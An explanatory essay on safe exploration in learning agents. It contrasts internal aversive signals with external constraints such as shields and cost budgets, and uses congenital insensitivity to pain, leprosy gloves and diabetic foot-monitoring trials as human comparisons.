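# Internal Aversive Signals and External Constraints for Safe Exploration in Learning Agents

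## What is safe exploration, and what are the two approaches to it?

Safe exploration is the problem of letting an agent learn by trial and error without causing unacceptable harm as it learns. An agent is any system that chooses actions and changes its behaviour according to their results, such as a robot, a program or an animal. It has to try actions whose results it cannot yet predict, and some of them can injure a bystander or wreck the agent. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) described safe exploration as arguably the most studied of the accident risks it listed. A later reassessment, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), defines the aim as minimising the harm that arises from the learning process.

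Proposed remedies fall roughly into two groups. One gives the agent an internal signal of harm to learn from, much as animals learn from pain. The other constrains the agent from outside, either by capping how much harm it may cause or by blocking dangerous actions.

### How a robot learns from reward

Most of this research uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent adjusts its behaviour to collect more of a numerical reward. For example, a robot mopping a kitchen floor is at each moment in a *state*, which includes its position, how wet the mop is, and which tiles are still dirty. It chooses an *action*, such as rolling forward or lowering the mop. It then receives a *reward*, say 1 point for each tile it cleans, and enters a new state. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state.

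Immediate reward is a poor guide by itself, because rolling across clean floor towards a dirty corner earns nothing until the robot arrives. So the robot also learns a *value* for each state: the total reward it can expect from there on, with later rewards counting for less. If every step of delay shrinks a reward by a factor of 0.9, a tile that the robot will clean on its second step from now is worth 0.9 points today. Mahajan (2025), in *Safe Learning in Humans and Machines*, gives the standard rule for learning these values:

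V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + γV(s′) − V(s) ]

V(s) is the current estimate for the old state, r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, γ is the discount (0.9 here) and α is a small learning rate. The term in brackets measures how much better or worse the outcome was than the estimate. Suppose the robot rates a spot beside a dirty tile at 0.5, then cleans the tile, earns 1 point, and reaches a state where it expects no further reward. The term in brackets is then 0.5, and with α at 0.1 the estimate rises to 0.55. Over many repetitions, these corrections also raise the estimates for earlier states that lead to the tile.

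A robot that always took its best-rated action would never discover a faster way to mop. It has to *explore*, which means sometimes taking an action that does not look best in order to find out what happens. One common method, epsilon-greedy, picks a random action a small fraction of the time. Another, R-max, rates every action as excellent until the agent has tried it.

### Why ordinary exploration is dangerous

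Amodei and colleagues point out that neither recipe includes any way to avoid danger. In the version retold in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), the mopping robot may try putting the mop into an electrical outlet. Suppose that is one of ten actions the robot can take when it is beside an outlet. If it acts at random 5% of the time, it will do this about once in every 200 decisions there. Optimism is worse, since it leads the R-max robot to try the outlet precisely because it has never done so.

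Standard reinforcement learning tolerates such mistakes because it adds rewards and penalties into a single total. If the robot loses 50 points for a shock and gains one for each tile it cleans, fifty clean tiles make up for the shock. Mahajan, Tong and colleagues (2025) observe in *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making* that most methods for balancing exploration and exploitation rely on rewards offsetting penalties in this way. This fails when damage accumulates beyond repair, or when the agent "dies" before it can benefit from what it has learned.

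The reward sum can reflect a robot's destruction, since a robot that electrocutes itself earns nothing afterwards. A fully trained policy would therefore avoid the outlet, but the robot learns to do so by electrocuting itself, usually more than once. In *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot, to walk with PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm. Averaged across ten runs, it fell 17,458 times in 16 million steps. A simulated robot can be reset after each fall, but in *SafeFall*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025) warn that a single uncontrolled fall can leave a physical full-scale humanoid of 30 to 80 kg completely inoperable.

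Engineers therefore train agents in simulation where they can. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei doubt that simulation will always be enough, because some things, especially human behaviour, are very hard to simulate faithfully. They expect more learning to move into the real world as a result.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as a safe mistake. One definition requires every mistake to be reversible, so that the agent can always return to its earlier state. This suits a quadcopter high above the ground, which has time to recover from almost any mistake. Ray and colleagues reject it as a general standard because it forbids good irreversible actions as well as bad ones. For example, a kitchen robot could never crack an egg. They prefer that the designer specify the harm and measure it as a *cost*, a number kept separate from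 the reward for the task.

### An internal signal or an external limit

An *aversive signal* is a quantity inside the agent that rises with harm or expected harm and pushes behaviour away from it. Pain is the natural model. Seymour (2019), in *Pain*, uses the example of a child who touches a hot stove. Pulling away limits that burn, but most of the benefit comes from the child leaving stoves alone afterwards. Seymour distinguishes pain, as the signal that teaches this avoidance, from *nociception*, the detection of damaging or nearly damaging stimuli, which provides its input.

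The term does not imply that a machine feels anything. In *Nociception as a Control Primitive* (2026), for instance, the agent's decision-making component receives a number that rises when an activity loads a worn part of the body and falls when the agent shifts to other work. The component does not have access to the true wear.

An *external constraint* is a limit on an agent's behaviour that is set and enforced by something other than the agent's own preferences. A simple example, from OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), is a barrier around a factory robot arm. Another is a *shield*, which uses a formal safety rule and a model of the world to rule out actions that could lead to a violation. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the shield replaces the policy's chosen action only when that action is not permissible.

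An aversive signal usually teaches an agent only after some harm has occurred. An agent that doesn't start out with a fear of hot things has to be burned before it learns to avoid them. An external constraint can prevent that first burn, but only if someone anticipated the danger. Amodei and colleagues describe a robot helicopter with a hard-coded manoeuvre that overrides its policy whenever it comes too close to the ground. This works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them. Amodei and colleagues doubt that anyone could list every possible failure for an agent that runs a power grid.

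*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares agents with and without a shield in a small test. Agents crossed a slippery grid, earning 1 point for reaching the goal and losing 1 point for sliding into lava. The agent that had only this penalty to learn from earned a reasonable reward but kept sliding into lava throughout training. The agents with a shield earned high reward early and slid in only a few times. The test favored shields because the software could compute the risk of every action in every state from a model of the grid. An agent learning in a kitchen would not be given such a model.

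### Four questions behind the contrast

"Internal versus external" bundles together four questions that have separate answers.

Safe exploration methods differ in what detects harm, which can be a sensor in the agent's body, a cost function written by a designer, or a model that predicts harm. They also differ in whether the agent may trade harm against reward. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) arranges methods on a scale from soft to hard. Methods at the soft end penalize violations, so the agent may still commit one if the reward is large enough. Methods at the hard end use filters that forbid violations outright, but they need an accurate model and are often overcautious.

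Mechanisms also differ in how long their effects last. Some change what the agent will do later, while others change only what it does now, and the child at the stove has both kinds. Finally, mechanisms differ in who can adjust them or switch them off, and in particular whether the agent can.

| Method | What detects harm? | Can the agent trade harm for reward? | Does it change learning or the present action? | Who can alter or disable it? |
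|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty (cost times a fixed price, subtracted from reward) | The designer's cost function | Yes, at the fixed price | Learning; it blocks nothing | The designer |
| Constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP (a budget for expected total cost) | The designer's cost function | Within the budget | Learning; by itself it blocks nothing | The designer, who sets the budget |
| Shield | A safety rule and a model, before the harm occurs | No, apart from any small risk the designer allows | The present action; learning only indirectly | Whoever runs the software |
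| Reflex | Sensors in the body | Rarely; an urgent goal can override it | The present action | Evolution set it; the animal's brain can damp it |

The reflex doesn't fit neatly into either approach. It is inside the body, but it works much like an external shield because it acts immediately, while learning happens in other systems. The animal also has some control over it. According to Seymour, the brain can suppress incoming nociceptive signals at the spinal cord when escape or a large reward matters more than the injury.

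A designer writes the penalty into the code, but it works rather like pain because it lowers the value of whatever led to the harm without blocking any action.

Meng and colleagues tested a reflex-like system on a full-scale humanoid robot. The system monitors the robot's own motion sensors and takes over only when it predicts a fall that the robot can no longer avoid, making the robot fall in the least damaging way. This reduced peak contact forces by 68.3% compared with unprotected falls, but it doesn't teach the robot to walk better.

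Several methods combine the two approaches. OpenAI explains one with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. Under a fixed penalty, the designer sets the fine in advance, and if trips pay well enough, reckless driving is profitable. Under a constraint, the designer sets an acceptable collision rate instead, and the training algorithm raises the fine until the car meets that limit. The car still learns from the fine, even though the designer specified a limit.

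Setting a budget does not ensure that the car stays within it. Ray and colleagues, who favour constraints, acknowledge that a CMDP defines which policies are acceptable but not how to keep to the limits while the agent is still exploring. In the Go1 experiments, Daneshmand and colleagues gave two standard CMDP algorithms a limit of 0.05 falls per episode. With one of them, the robot settled at 0.96 falls per episode and fell 37,364 times over the whole of training, more than twice as often as with unconstrained PPO. Both algorithms met the limit on a simpler simulated robot, for which staying upright was easy.

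Their own method, SafeExplorer, mixes the two approaches differently. A separate recovery controller takes over whenever the robot leaves a safe region, and training also pushes the main policy to imitate successful recoveries. Falls on the Go1 dropped to 830, but that figure excludes falls from training the recovery controller. Including them reduces the advantage over PPO from 21-fold to 2.8-fold.

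Afterwards, they switched off the recovery controller to test what the policy had learned for itself. On Ant, another simulated walker, the policy fell 90 times during evaluation, compared with 939 for PPO. On the Go1, it earned less reward without the controller than with it, so it had only partly learned to manage on its own.

### Why people who cannot feel pain are a useful comparison

People with congenital insensitivity to pain, a group of rare inherited conditions, are born unable to feel pain. They have to avoid injury by following learned rules and getting help from other people. Their position is close to that of a robot that has constraints but no aversive signal. Engineers cannot test the effect of removing such a signal from an artificial agent with comparable abilities to a person's, because no such agent exists.

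The comparison has limits. A parent can tell a child that stoves burn, and the child can apply this to stoves in other houses. Seymour lists instruction, observation and planning among the ways people learn about harm, besides reflexes and simple conditioning. Mahajan adds that evolution gives animals a head start, including a wariness of unfamiliar objects before they have any experience. A robot that begins with random movements has none of these advantages, and its body does not heal.

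Patients' failures are therefore stronger evidence about robots than their successes. If rules and attentive teachers fail to protect a person with all these advantages, they will probably not protect a robot that understands the rules less well. When a person does stay safe, intelligence may have contributed more than the rules did. Robots do have a few advantages of their own, since they can practise in a simulator and their owners can replace damaged parts.

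## How do people who cannot feel pain avoid injury, and where do their rules fail?

People born unable to feel pain avoid injury mostly by routine. They keep away from common dangers and check their bodies for injuries they would otherwise miss. GeneReviews' *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain Overview*, an entry in an online medical reference, estimates that about one person in a million has the condition, based on fewer than 30 known cases in the UK.

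### What is missing and what remains

Pain from an injury normally begins in nociceptors, the nerve cells that respond to damaging heat, pressure or chemicals. Faults in any of several genes can disable these cells. One such gene, *SCN9A*, encodes a sodium channel, a pore in the cell membrane that nociceptors need to fire. *An SCN9A channelopathy causes congenital inability to experience pain* (Cox, Reimann and colleagues, 2006) traced the insensitivity of six children from northern Pakistan to this gene. Cultured cells given the children's versions of the gene carried no more current than cells without the channel.

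Faults in another gene, *NTRK1*, stop nociceptors from developing at all. Sweat glands depend on the same gene. According to GeneReviews' *NTRK1 Congenital Insensitivity to Pain with Anhidrosis*, people with this form can't sweat and have a poor sense of temperature, and most have some intellectual disability.

People who cannot feel pain often keep their other senses. All six children in the Pakistani families could feel touch, tickle, pressure, warmth and cold. When an examiner squeezed their Achilles tendon, they felt the squeeze but did not find it unpleasant. *Clinical features for diagnosis and management of patients with PRDM12 congenital insensitivity to pain* (Zhang, Sharif and colleagues, 2016) describes a third form in which people can also still feel touch.

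| Gene | Nociceptors | Other senses | Accompanying problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SCN9A* | Present but unable to signal | Touch, temperature and position normal; no sense of smell | Usually none affecting intelligence or sweating |
| *PRDM12* | Abnormal development | Touch and smell normal; harmful heat and cold go unrecognised | Few tears; repeated bacterial infections |
| *NTRK1* | Absent | Touch, vibration and position normal; temperature sense impaired | No sweating; usually intellectual disability; repeated bacterial infections |

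Surviving senses protect people less than one might expect. Ford and Wilkins (1938), in *Congenital Universal Insensitiveness to Pain*, examined a nine-year-old boy with an IQ of 104 who noticed slight differences in temperature at once. A few months earlier he had sat on a hot radiator until it left an ulcer two inches by three at the base of his spine. He could presumably feel that the radiator was hot, but the feeling gave him no reason to get up. (His insensitivity may not have been complete. He once complained of a stomach ache, and he refused to let a dentist pull a tooth without anaesthetic.)

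### The rules families live by

There are no agreed guidelines for living with the condition. Advice comes from families and from clinicians who have each seen a handful of patients.

Care consists mainly of regular inspection. Parents check the child every day for injuries the child hasn't noticed, and Zhang and colleagues recommend that patients keep checking their own hands, feet and joints as adults. Children with *NTRK1* faults also need the surface of their eyes checked daily, because a scratch on a numb cornea can turn into an ulcer. Patients should see a dentist at least every six months, and an orthopaedic surgeon and an eye doctor at least once a year.

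People who cannot feel pain are mostly advised to avoid heat. They can tell hot from cold but cannot sense that a drink is burning their tongue, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Congenital insensitivity to pain*. GeneReviews therefore recommends avoiding hot food, hot showers and hot baths, and putting a guard around every heater. Children who cannot sweat can also overheat. In *Multidisciplinary Approach for Dental Management of Congenital Insensitivity to Pain with Anhidrosis*, Abdel-bari, Fawzy and colleagues (2026) gave one nine-year-old boy an underarm sensor that sent his temperature to his parents' phone. The parents found it helpful, but the clinicians did not check the readings.

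Children who cannot feel pain should avoid jumping and contact sports, but swimming, cycling and ballet are good for them because they build strength and balance. Teachers should get help after any accident, even if the child seems fine. Human Disease Genes' *SCN9A*, a web page for families and doctors, suggests keeping a broken limb in plaster for longer than usual. It also tells parents to carry a letter explaining that pressing on an injury to check for pain is useless.

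Steven Pete, an American with the condition, described a simpler rule to MEL Magazine. His parents trained him and his brother, who also could not feel pain, to say "ouch" whenever they knocked into something, as a reminder to stop and check for damage. Pete still says it as an adult. The rule replaces one function of pain, which is to interrupt what a person is doing. But it depends on noticing the knock, so it does nothing about damage that builds up without a knock.

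### Do injuries fall with age?

In *Removing the Obstacles*, published by NORD, an American organisation for people with rare diseases, Pete writes that he eventually learned to detect injuries and protect himself, but "at a steep price". But Hayasaki, who met him when he was 37 and had broken about 70 bones, writes in *Pain Relievers* that he never learned to avoid injury and still gets hurt a lot. Both accounts could be right if he became better at finding injuries than at preventing them.

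Another patient seems to have avoided injury better. *Neuropathic pain in a patient with congenital insensitivity to pain* describes a 37-year-old woman with a faulty *SCN9A* gene whose burns, minor fractures and injuries to the tongue and eye all happened in childhood. Her history was otherwise unremarkable until she developed symptoms she describes as pain after giving birth.

Some of the improvement may simply come from growing up. Affected toddlers often look clumsy between two and four because they bump into things and walk heavily, but Human Disease Genes reports that this corrects itself with age and contact with other children. Impulsive behaviour in the *NTRK1* form also tends to ease. *Congenital Insensitivity/Indifference to Pain*, written for parents by the British charity Contact, calls involved doctors an absolute necessity, especially in the first ten years.

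The five adults whom Zhang and colleagues interviewed, aged 23 to 57, were all of normal intelligence, but each had lost the end of a finger or toe after a minor injury became infected. One had also lost a leg below the knee, and two had no useful sight in one eye. The paper doesn't date most of these injuries, and nobody in this literature seems to have counted injuries year by year. Accidents probably become less frequent with age, but the damage from them accumulates.

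### Biting that starts before any rule can

Rules first fail in infancy, before a child can understand them. The Scientist's *Life without Pain* describes a baby with faults in the *NTRK1* gene who developed severe teething sores at four months. His first teeth fell out two months later, and he then bit off part of his tongue while hardly making a sound. X-rays revealed a skull fracture that nobody had noticed.

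Children with the condition typically bite themselves. All six of the children studied by Cox and colleagues had injured their lips or tongue in their first four years, and two had lost a third of the tongue. Parents also can't apply protective rules until they know their child needs them. According to Human Disease Genes, most children with *SCN9A* faults are not diagnosed until they are between five and eight, and authorities have temporarily removed many of them from their parents on suspicion of abuse.

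Dentists help infants who bite themselves by filing down sharp teeth, fitting a mouth guard or, in bad cases, pulling the teeth out. Abdullah, Fakhruddin and Samsudin (2015), in *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain without Anhidrosis*, suggest showing children photographs of lip injuries to teach them not to bite, but warn that the habit may continue during sleep. Their patient, a four-year-old, had bitten off the tip of his tongue and the end of an index finger.

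A mouth guard works at night because the child doesn't have to remember anything. Abdel-bari and colleagues fitted their nine-year-old patient with a hard acrylic one. Six months later he was biting his lips and tongue much less, and an ulcer on his tongue had healed. He was also getting counselling and doing jaw exercises, so the guard may not account for all of the improvement.

### Dangers nobody had listed

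When the boy who sat on the radiator was five, someone threw sand into his left eye, and he didn't mention it. His mother noticed the inflammation several days later. By then the cornea had an ulcer, and his sight in that eye never fully recovered. Parents might now be warned about dust, along with bleach, onions and wind, but it is hard to see how anyone could list every way a child might hurt an eye.

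Many of these rules are made only after an injury. In *Big Brain Energy* (2020), an article in the student newspaper The Daily Campus, Pete recalls breaking his leg at a roller-skating rink and realising that people were pointing at the blood on his trousers. The bone had come through the skin. His family then banned him from skating until he was much older. Pain might not have prevented that fall, but a child who feels pain gets warnings from earlier, smaller falls and doesn't need bystanders to point out a broken leg.

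Sometimes there is no accident to learn from. The five adults in Zhang's study reported infections that appeared overnight in their hands and feet, with no injury they could recall. Saying "ouch" after a knock would not have caught these infections, but a daily inspection might have. The patients reported that antibacterial cream worked well if they applied it early.

### Joints that wear out without hurting

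Standing in one position, sleeping on one side and walking on a sprained ankle all do a little damage. Most people shift their weight, turn over or limp before the damage adds up, usually without thinking. Gwern's essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, which treats pain as a check on faulty learning, cites bed sores as proof that even lying on a bed harms someone who never moves.

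Without these small corrections, joints can slowly break down, a condition doctors call Charcot joint. GeneReviews reports that almost all older patients have Charcot joints, most often in the ankles, hips and lower spine. Zhang and colleagues state that everyone with *SCN9A* or *NTRK1* faults has at least one by the mid-teens and several after age 20.

Avoiding obvious accidents does not seem to be enough to protect the joints. *Optical genome mapping identifies a homozygous deletion* (Boughalem, Ciorna-Monferrato and colleagues, 2024) describes a family in which a young boy had fractured his skull several times. His aunt, who had the same genetic fault, had damaged joints but no history of fractures or self-injury.

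A rule could in principle replace the missing corrections, and Abdullah and colleagues recommend changing posture to take pressure off bones and joints. But a person would have to follow that rule all day, even while thinking about something else, and could not follow it while asleep. Late warnings are also of little use. Pete told the BBC's *Congenital analgesia* that he feels his severe arthritis as a throbbing compression rather than as pain. His joints were already badly damaged by the time he could feel it.

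None of Zhang's five adults appeared to have significant Charcot joints, and the researchers could not explain why. Two could feel some pain in parts of the body, which might have helped, but that would not explain the other three. Four of the five came from one extended family and had the same variant. Missing pain is still the most obvious cause of the joint damage in the other forms, but it may not be the only cause.

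### Fractures and illnesses that stay hidden

A rule to see a doctor after an injury works only if somebody knows about the injury. Ford and Wilkins's first patient was hospitalized at age five with a swollen foot, and X-rays showed a fracture that had already begun to heal. A large rock had landed on the foot several months earlier, and he had kept running and playing. Later X-rays showed an old fracture of unknown date in his other foot.

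The body gives some signs of injury other than pain. Most of the children whom Cox and colleagues examined had suffered fractures or bone infections, which doctors recognised only in retrospect because the child had limped or stopped using a limb. GeneReviews now recommends that doctors investigate swelling, a limp or an underused limb with an X-ray and a blood test for inflammation. An observer can see these signs even when the patient feels no pain, but by then the injury may be old.

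Internal damage is even harder to spot. An MRI scan of the boy with the night guard showed signs of inflammation deep in his pelvis, which a skin check would have missed. Women with the condition can give birth without pain, and in one case doctors were slow to find that the mother had fractured her pelvis.

### Dangers accepted for a reward

Cox and colleagues began their research because of a ten-year-old Pakistani boy who put knives through his arms and walked on burning coals in street theatre. He died around his fourteenth birthday after jumping off a house roof, before the researchers could examine him. They never tested his DNA, but his mother carried one faulty copy of *SCN9A*, so he probably had the same condition as the six children.

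The boy almost certainly knew the danger, since his act relied on an audience that knew coals burn people. The older children in the study also knew what should hurt, and would pretend to be in pain after a football tackle. But the boy had no reason to care about the danger that outweighed the attention, and perhaps money, he got from performing. The jump is weaker evidence, because the paper gives no motive for it.

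Ford and Wilkins's second patient, an eight-year-old, got into fights with bigger boys, and his disregard of injuries gave him a short-term advantage. He could feel fear, and would not go into the yard because a big dog was often there. An outside penalty only works if the person minds it, and many of the usual ones work by hurting, so physical punishment was a poor substitute for pain. His father said that whipping and slaps did not make him cry, although blows with a stick did.

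*When Pain Cannot Protect* (Rangith, 2026) describes the same problem in a woman in her early twenties with an *SCN9A* fault, autistic traits and emotionally unstable personality disorder. She was in an acute psychiatric ward after an overdose and repeated self-harm. She had already injured herself in minor ways but still had access to dangerous items, including boiling water. She then scalded herself so severely that she needed treatment in a specialist burns unit. She showed little sign of pain even while staff cleaned and dressed the wound.

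Many people who feel pain also harm themselves, so the case can't establish that pain would have stopped her. It shows more clearly what went wrong on the ward, where staff judged risk partly by how distressed a patient looked, and her distress did not match her injuries. Rangith recommends safeguards that don't depend on pain: removing hazards early and keeping them away, recording injuries on a body map, and examining wounds on a schedule whether or not the patient complains.

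### How much of the harm comes from missing pain?

Abdel-bari and colleagues quote earlier observations in which nearly 20% of children who can neither feel pain nor sweat died before the age of three. They add that outcomes have improved considerably with earlier diagnosis, closer monitoring and better care, but they give no updated rate. An untreated fever can kill these children, so painlessness alone can't explain the 20%.

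Patients who sweat normally seem to fare better in early life. Cox and colleagues mention no increase in early deaths in their *SCN9A* families, but the children they examined were between four and fourteen years old, and the danger may come later. GeneReviews notes, without giving numbers, that few males with the condition are older than 20, and links this to risk-taking, picking fights and extreme sports. The National Library of Medicine also reports that repeated injuries often shorten patients' lives.

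Some people who cannot feel pain also have an intellectual disability, which may contribute to their injuries. *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain and Anhidrosis With Orthopedic and Self-Injury Complications* (Amin, Saeed and colleagues, 2024) describes a five-year-old boy with faults in the *NTRK1* gene who had lost three toes and a thumb after biting his nails and hitting hard or hot objects. Children with this form of the condition are often hyperactive and impulsive as well, and nobody can say how much each problem contributed to his behaviour. But Cox's six children and Zhang's five adults all had normal intelligence and still suffered serious injuries, so intellectual disability cannot be the main explanation in every case.

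Even in people of normal intelligence, the inability to feel pain doesn't explain every injury. Zhang's patients lost fingers and toes partly because they are unusually prone to *Staphylococcus* infections, for unknown reasons. In the family that Boughalem and colleagues studied, the boy's skull fractures came from a habit of tapping his head. He didn't stop because he felt no pain, but that doesn't explain why he started.

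Published cases are also a skewed sample. Ford and Wilkins recognised their three patients only by chance, and suspected that they had missed others among the thousands of children at their clinic. Doctors are more likely to diagnose and write up a child with missing fingers than a careful adult with a few scars. The aunt without fractures appears in the literature because of her nephew. The cases therefore probably exaggerate how often rules fail, but they are still good evidence of how rules can fail.

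### What a rule needs in order to work

A rule protects a person only if someone has foreseen the danger, the person is paying attention at the right moment, and the person wants to obey the rule more than they want what it forbids. The boy's parents had no rule that covered sand in his eye. Resting a joint is easy to prescribe but takes more attention than anyone can spare. The street performer knew that hot coals were dangerous and walked on them anyway.

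Pain usually guards against all of these failures because it can arise from a cause nobody foresaw, it interrupts whatever the person is doing, and it is unpleasant enough to compete with applause. A night guard or a locked kitchen works even when the person it protects is inattentive or unwilling, so barriers can help where teaching fails. Like other external constraints, though, a barrier only protects against dangers that someone foresaw.

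## Do artificial warnings and protective devices replace lost pain?

Congenital insensitivity to pain is too rare for large trials, but leprosy and diabetes damage the nerves that carry pain and affect far more people. About 20 million people have diabetes-related foot ulcers, according to *The Validity and Reliability of Self-Reported Adherence to Using Offloading Treatment*. Researchers have therefore been able to test whether an artificial warning can replace the missing signal, and whether people do better with a device they cannot take off.

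### Why people with leprosy lose their fingers

Paul Brand was a hand surgeon who spent many years treating patients at Carville, a leprosy hospital in Louisiana. The International Leprosy Association credits him with the idea that patients lose fingers and toes to infection, not because the disease makes flesh decay. Leprosy numbs the hand, the patient injures it without noticing, and the wound becomes infected.

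In *Bone loss in limbs with decreased or absent sensation*, MacMoran and Brand (1987) compared the X-rays of 367 patients with insensitive hands with the patients' medical histories and work. They attributed the bone loss to infection and injury in 98% of cases. Repeated pressure seemed to break down the soft tissue first, which let infection reach the bone.

Brand was judging his own theory, and patient histories are weaker evidence of cause than experiments. But the two researchers also concluded that splints and infection control could halt the bone loss at any stage. This supports his theory because splints don't affect the bacteria that cause leprosy.

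Brand (1993), in *The Gift Nobody Wants*, recalls seeing the same contrast between two clinics he ran each week. Patients with rheumatoid arthritis had fragile bones and misaligned joints but still had all their fingers, while his leprosy patients had strong bones and joints but were missing fingers.

He also describes Pedro, a leprosy patient who could still feel with one nickel-sized spot on his left palm. Pedro used it to test how hot a coffee cup was before he picked it up, and the hand stayed undamaged for fifteen years. If so small a patch of feeling could protect a hand, a few artificial sensors might do the same.

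### Brand's artificial pain system

Brand received funding from the US National Institutes of Health to build what he called a practical substitute for pain. Engineers at Louisiana State University made metal discs smaller than a shirt button, whose electrical resistance changed under pressure. Brand's team built several sensors into a glove and a sock and set limits for pressure and temperature.

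They first had to decide how much pressure was dangerous, and no single threshold worked. A hand can safely grip a fork but not a piece of broken glass. The worst damage came from ordinary loads repeated thousands of times, as in walking. An experiment on a pig had also shown that even one pound per square inch could injure skin if the pressure was constant.

Living tissue adjusts its own pain threshold as its condition changes. Brand estimates that inflammation makes an infected finger ten times more sensitive, which discourages its owner from using it. A sensor would have needed its own computer chip to track the state of the skin beneath it, so the team settled for fixed limits.

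The sensors also cost about $450 each and tended to fail after a few hundred uses, so one long walk could wear out a $2,000 sock. The team could not afford to let patients wear the glove while raking leaves or hammering, the activities it had hoped to make safe. Patients began to worry more about damaging the sensors than their hands.

The first warnings were painless. A device like a hearing aid hummed under normal pressure, buzzed for slight danger and made a piercing sound for real danger. A patient who turned a screwdriver too hard would hear the sound, assume the glove had given another false alarm, and keep turning. Blinking lights failed for the same reason.

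The team then tried electric shocks. A student built a small battery-powered coil that gave a painful but harmless shock, and the researchers taped it to the patient's armpit because leprosy usually spares the warmer parts of the body. Some volunteers dropped out. Those who stayed resented the shocks, which they saw as punishment for breaking rules rather than a sign that a hand was in danger.

Brand gave up hope for the project after watching a volunteer named Charles try to loosen a rusted bolt on a motorcycle engine. Charles put his weight behind the wrench, and the coil shocked him. He stopped, reached into his armpit and disconnected a wire. Then he forced the bolt loose and reconnected the wire. Brand decided that no system could succeed if it left patients free to choose. By then the project had taken five years and cost more than a million dollars.

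### How much does Charles prove?

The costs, the resentment and the story of Charles all come from Brand's memoir, which he published about twenty years after the project ended. He doesn't say how many volunteers took part, or compare how often people injured themselves with and without the glove. Gwern, whose essay retells the episode, writes that "patients" disabled the shocks, but Brand describes only one man doing so.

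Charles's behaviour is also weaker evidence of failure than Brand took it to be. The shock made him stop and think, which he would otherwise have had no reason to do. He switched the system off for one bolt and then chose to switch it back on, so the glove may have protected him for the rest of the day. Brand might reply that a numb hand can suffer serious damage in a few seconds, and that people will switch off the warning when the danger is greatest. Only a count of injuries could have shown which view was right.

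The failure of the painless alarms is also hard to interpret because short circuits set off false alarms, so a patient who ignored the noise was often right. Brand concluded that a warning has to hurt, but his experience also fits the simpler explanation that people ignore unreliable warnings.

Other engineers have since returned to the idea. The University of Cape Town's *Smart glove to help leprosy sufferers avert injury* (2013) announced that a hospital in New Delhi was testing a stretchable glove with sensors woven into the fabric. The glove detects heat and pressure. To predict where ulcers will form, it also records how each patient uses the hand during tasks such as cooking or cutting wood. *Tactile Sensory Feedback System to Predict and Prevent Peak Plantar Pressures* describes a similar project with socks. Neither announcement included results. The best evidence on warnings comes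 from diabetes research.

### Insoles that warn without hurting

Diabetes can numb the feet, and ulcers then tend to form where the sole carries the most pressure. Treatment and prevention both depend on *offloading*, or taking pressure off the vulnerable spot. People with normal feeling do this whenever they shift their weight.

Abbott and colleagues (2019) tested whether an alert could prompt the same movement. They ran an 18-month randomised trial in people with numb feet who had already had an ulcer. Sensors in an insole measured the pressure under the foot. One group received an alert by sound, light and vibration when the pressure stayed too high, while the control group received no feedback. *Adherence and the Diabetic Foot* describes a commercial system of this kind, SurroSense Rx, which sends alerts to a smartwatch.

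*The efficacy of custom-made offloading devices for diabetic foot ulcer prevention* reports that the alerts reduced the rate of new ulcers by 71%. The same review counts only ten recurrences, six in the control group and four in the group with alerts. Those numbers don't fit a 71% reduction, so they are probably counts of patients, some of whom had several ulcers. Either way, the result depends on very few people, and the margin of error runs from a 7% reduction to a 91% reduction.

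Among people who wore the insoles for at least 4.5 hours a day, the reduction was 86%. This comparison is less trustworthy than the main one, because people who wear the insoles consistently probably look after their feet in other ways too. But 4.5 hours is well short of a full day, so the insoles may help people who don't wear them all the time.

*Stepping Forward*, which gives the number of patients as 46, reports from the pressure readings that the control group had more bouts of high pressure as the trial went on. The patients who received alerts learned to shift their weight before an alert came. The difference between the groups became statistically significant after 16 weeks. So the alerts interrupted people at dangerous moments and also changed how they stood and walked, which is the kind of lasting effect that pain usually has.

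Some insoles protect the foot without giving a warning, by spreading the load away from places likely to ulcerate. In a 12-month trial by Collings and colleagues, 22.5% of people with such insoles developed an ulcer, compared with 33.3% of the control group. The review gives no statistical test of that difference, so chance could explain it. The wearer only has to put the shoe on, but cannot learn anything from a passive insole.

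### Checking the temperature of the feet

Skin that is close to ulcerating becomes inflamed, which makes it warmer. Patients can check for this warmth at home with an infrared thermometer. *Effect of thermometry on the prevention of diabetic foot ulcers* describes a method in which patients measure the temperature at six places on each foot twice a day. If one place is more than 2.2°C warmer than the matching place on the other foot for two days in a row, an ulcer may be forming there.

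Lavery and colleagues (2007) gave 59 people thermometers and followed them for 15 months. *Efficacy of at home monitoring of foot temperature for risk reduction* reports that 8.5% of them developed ulcers, compared with 29.3% of the control group. In the thermometer group, 38 people found a hot spot and responded by walking an average of 1,725 fewer steps a day. Their responses varied so much that some people probably didn't cut back at all.

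People who took the measurements regularly were much less likely to develop ulcers. Of those who stayed free of ulcers, 92% had measured their feet on more than half of the required days. Only five of the 59 people (8.5%) developed an ulcer, and four of those five (80%) had not measured that often. Five cases are too few to be strong evidence for the thermometer. The four may also have neglected their feet generally, and skipping the thermometer may have been a sign of that neglect.

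In the Norwegian trial *A pilot study testing the feasibility of skin temperature monitoring*, patients took their measurements very reliably but had no fewer recurrences than the control group. The two groups contacted the study nurse equally often, whereas in Lavery's trial, 53% of the thermometer group contacted the nurse with concerns about their feet, compared with 31% of the control group. Perhaps a temperature reading helps only if it leads someone to rest the foot or get help, and the Norwegian control group was already getting that help.

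The Norwegian trial had only 41 patients and lasted a year, so it could easily have missed a real benefit. *The cost-effectiveness and cost-utility of at-home infrared temperature monitoring* makes this point, but also notes that the earlier positive trials all came from one research group in one part of the United States. It also suggests why few Dutch patients use the method. They may have to buy the thermometer themselves, and those who already monitor their blood sugar may not want another daily task.

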